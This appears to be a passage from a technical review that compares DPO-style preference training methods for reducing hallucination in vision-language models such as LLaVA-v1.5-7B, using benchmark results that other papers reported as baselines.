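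The mDPO row in the main DA-DPO comparison matches the numbers that Wang and colleagues published, so it is not an independent re-test. It still allows a rough comparison of the two repairs, because Qiu and colleagues followed the mDPO setup when they trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 10,000 VLFeedback pairs. On AMBER, the hallucination rate was 29.7 per cent for DA-DPO and 24.5 per cent for mDPO, with nearly equal coverage (53.0 and 52.4 per cent). CHAIRs was 48.3 per cent for DA-DPO and 35.7 per cent for mDPO. On these data, mDPO's added image comparison reduced hallucination more than DA-DPO's reweighting of the pairs.

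Papers about rival methods also provide outside tests of repaired objectives when they use them as baselines. In the CW-DPO experiments, OPA-DPO, which makes corrected answers more probable before preference training, beat plain DPO by 2.4 points on NoCaps and 2.3 on MMBench. DPO-Shift did less well in the ACPO experiments, where it beat DPO on POPE by 2.11 points with the 14B model but by only 0.02 with the 8B model, trained on the same data.
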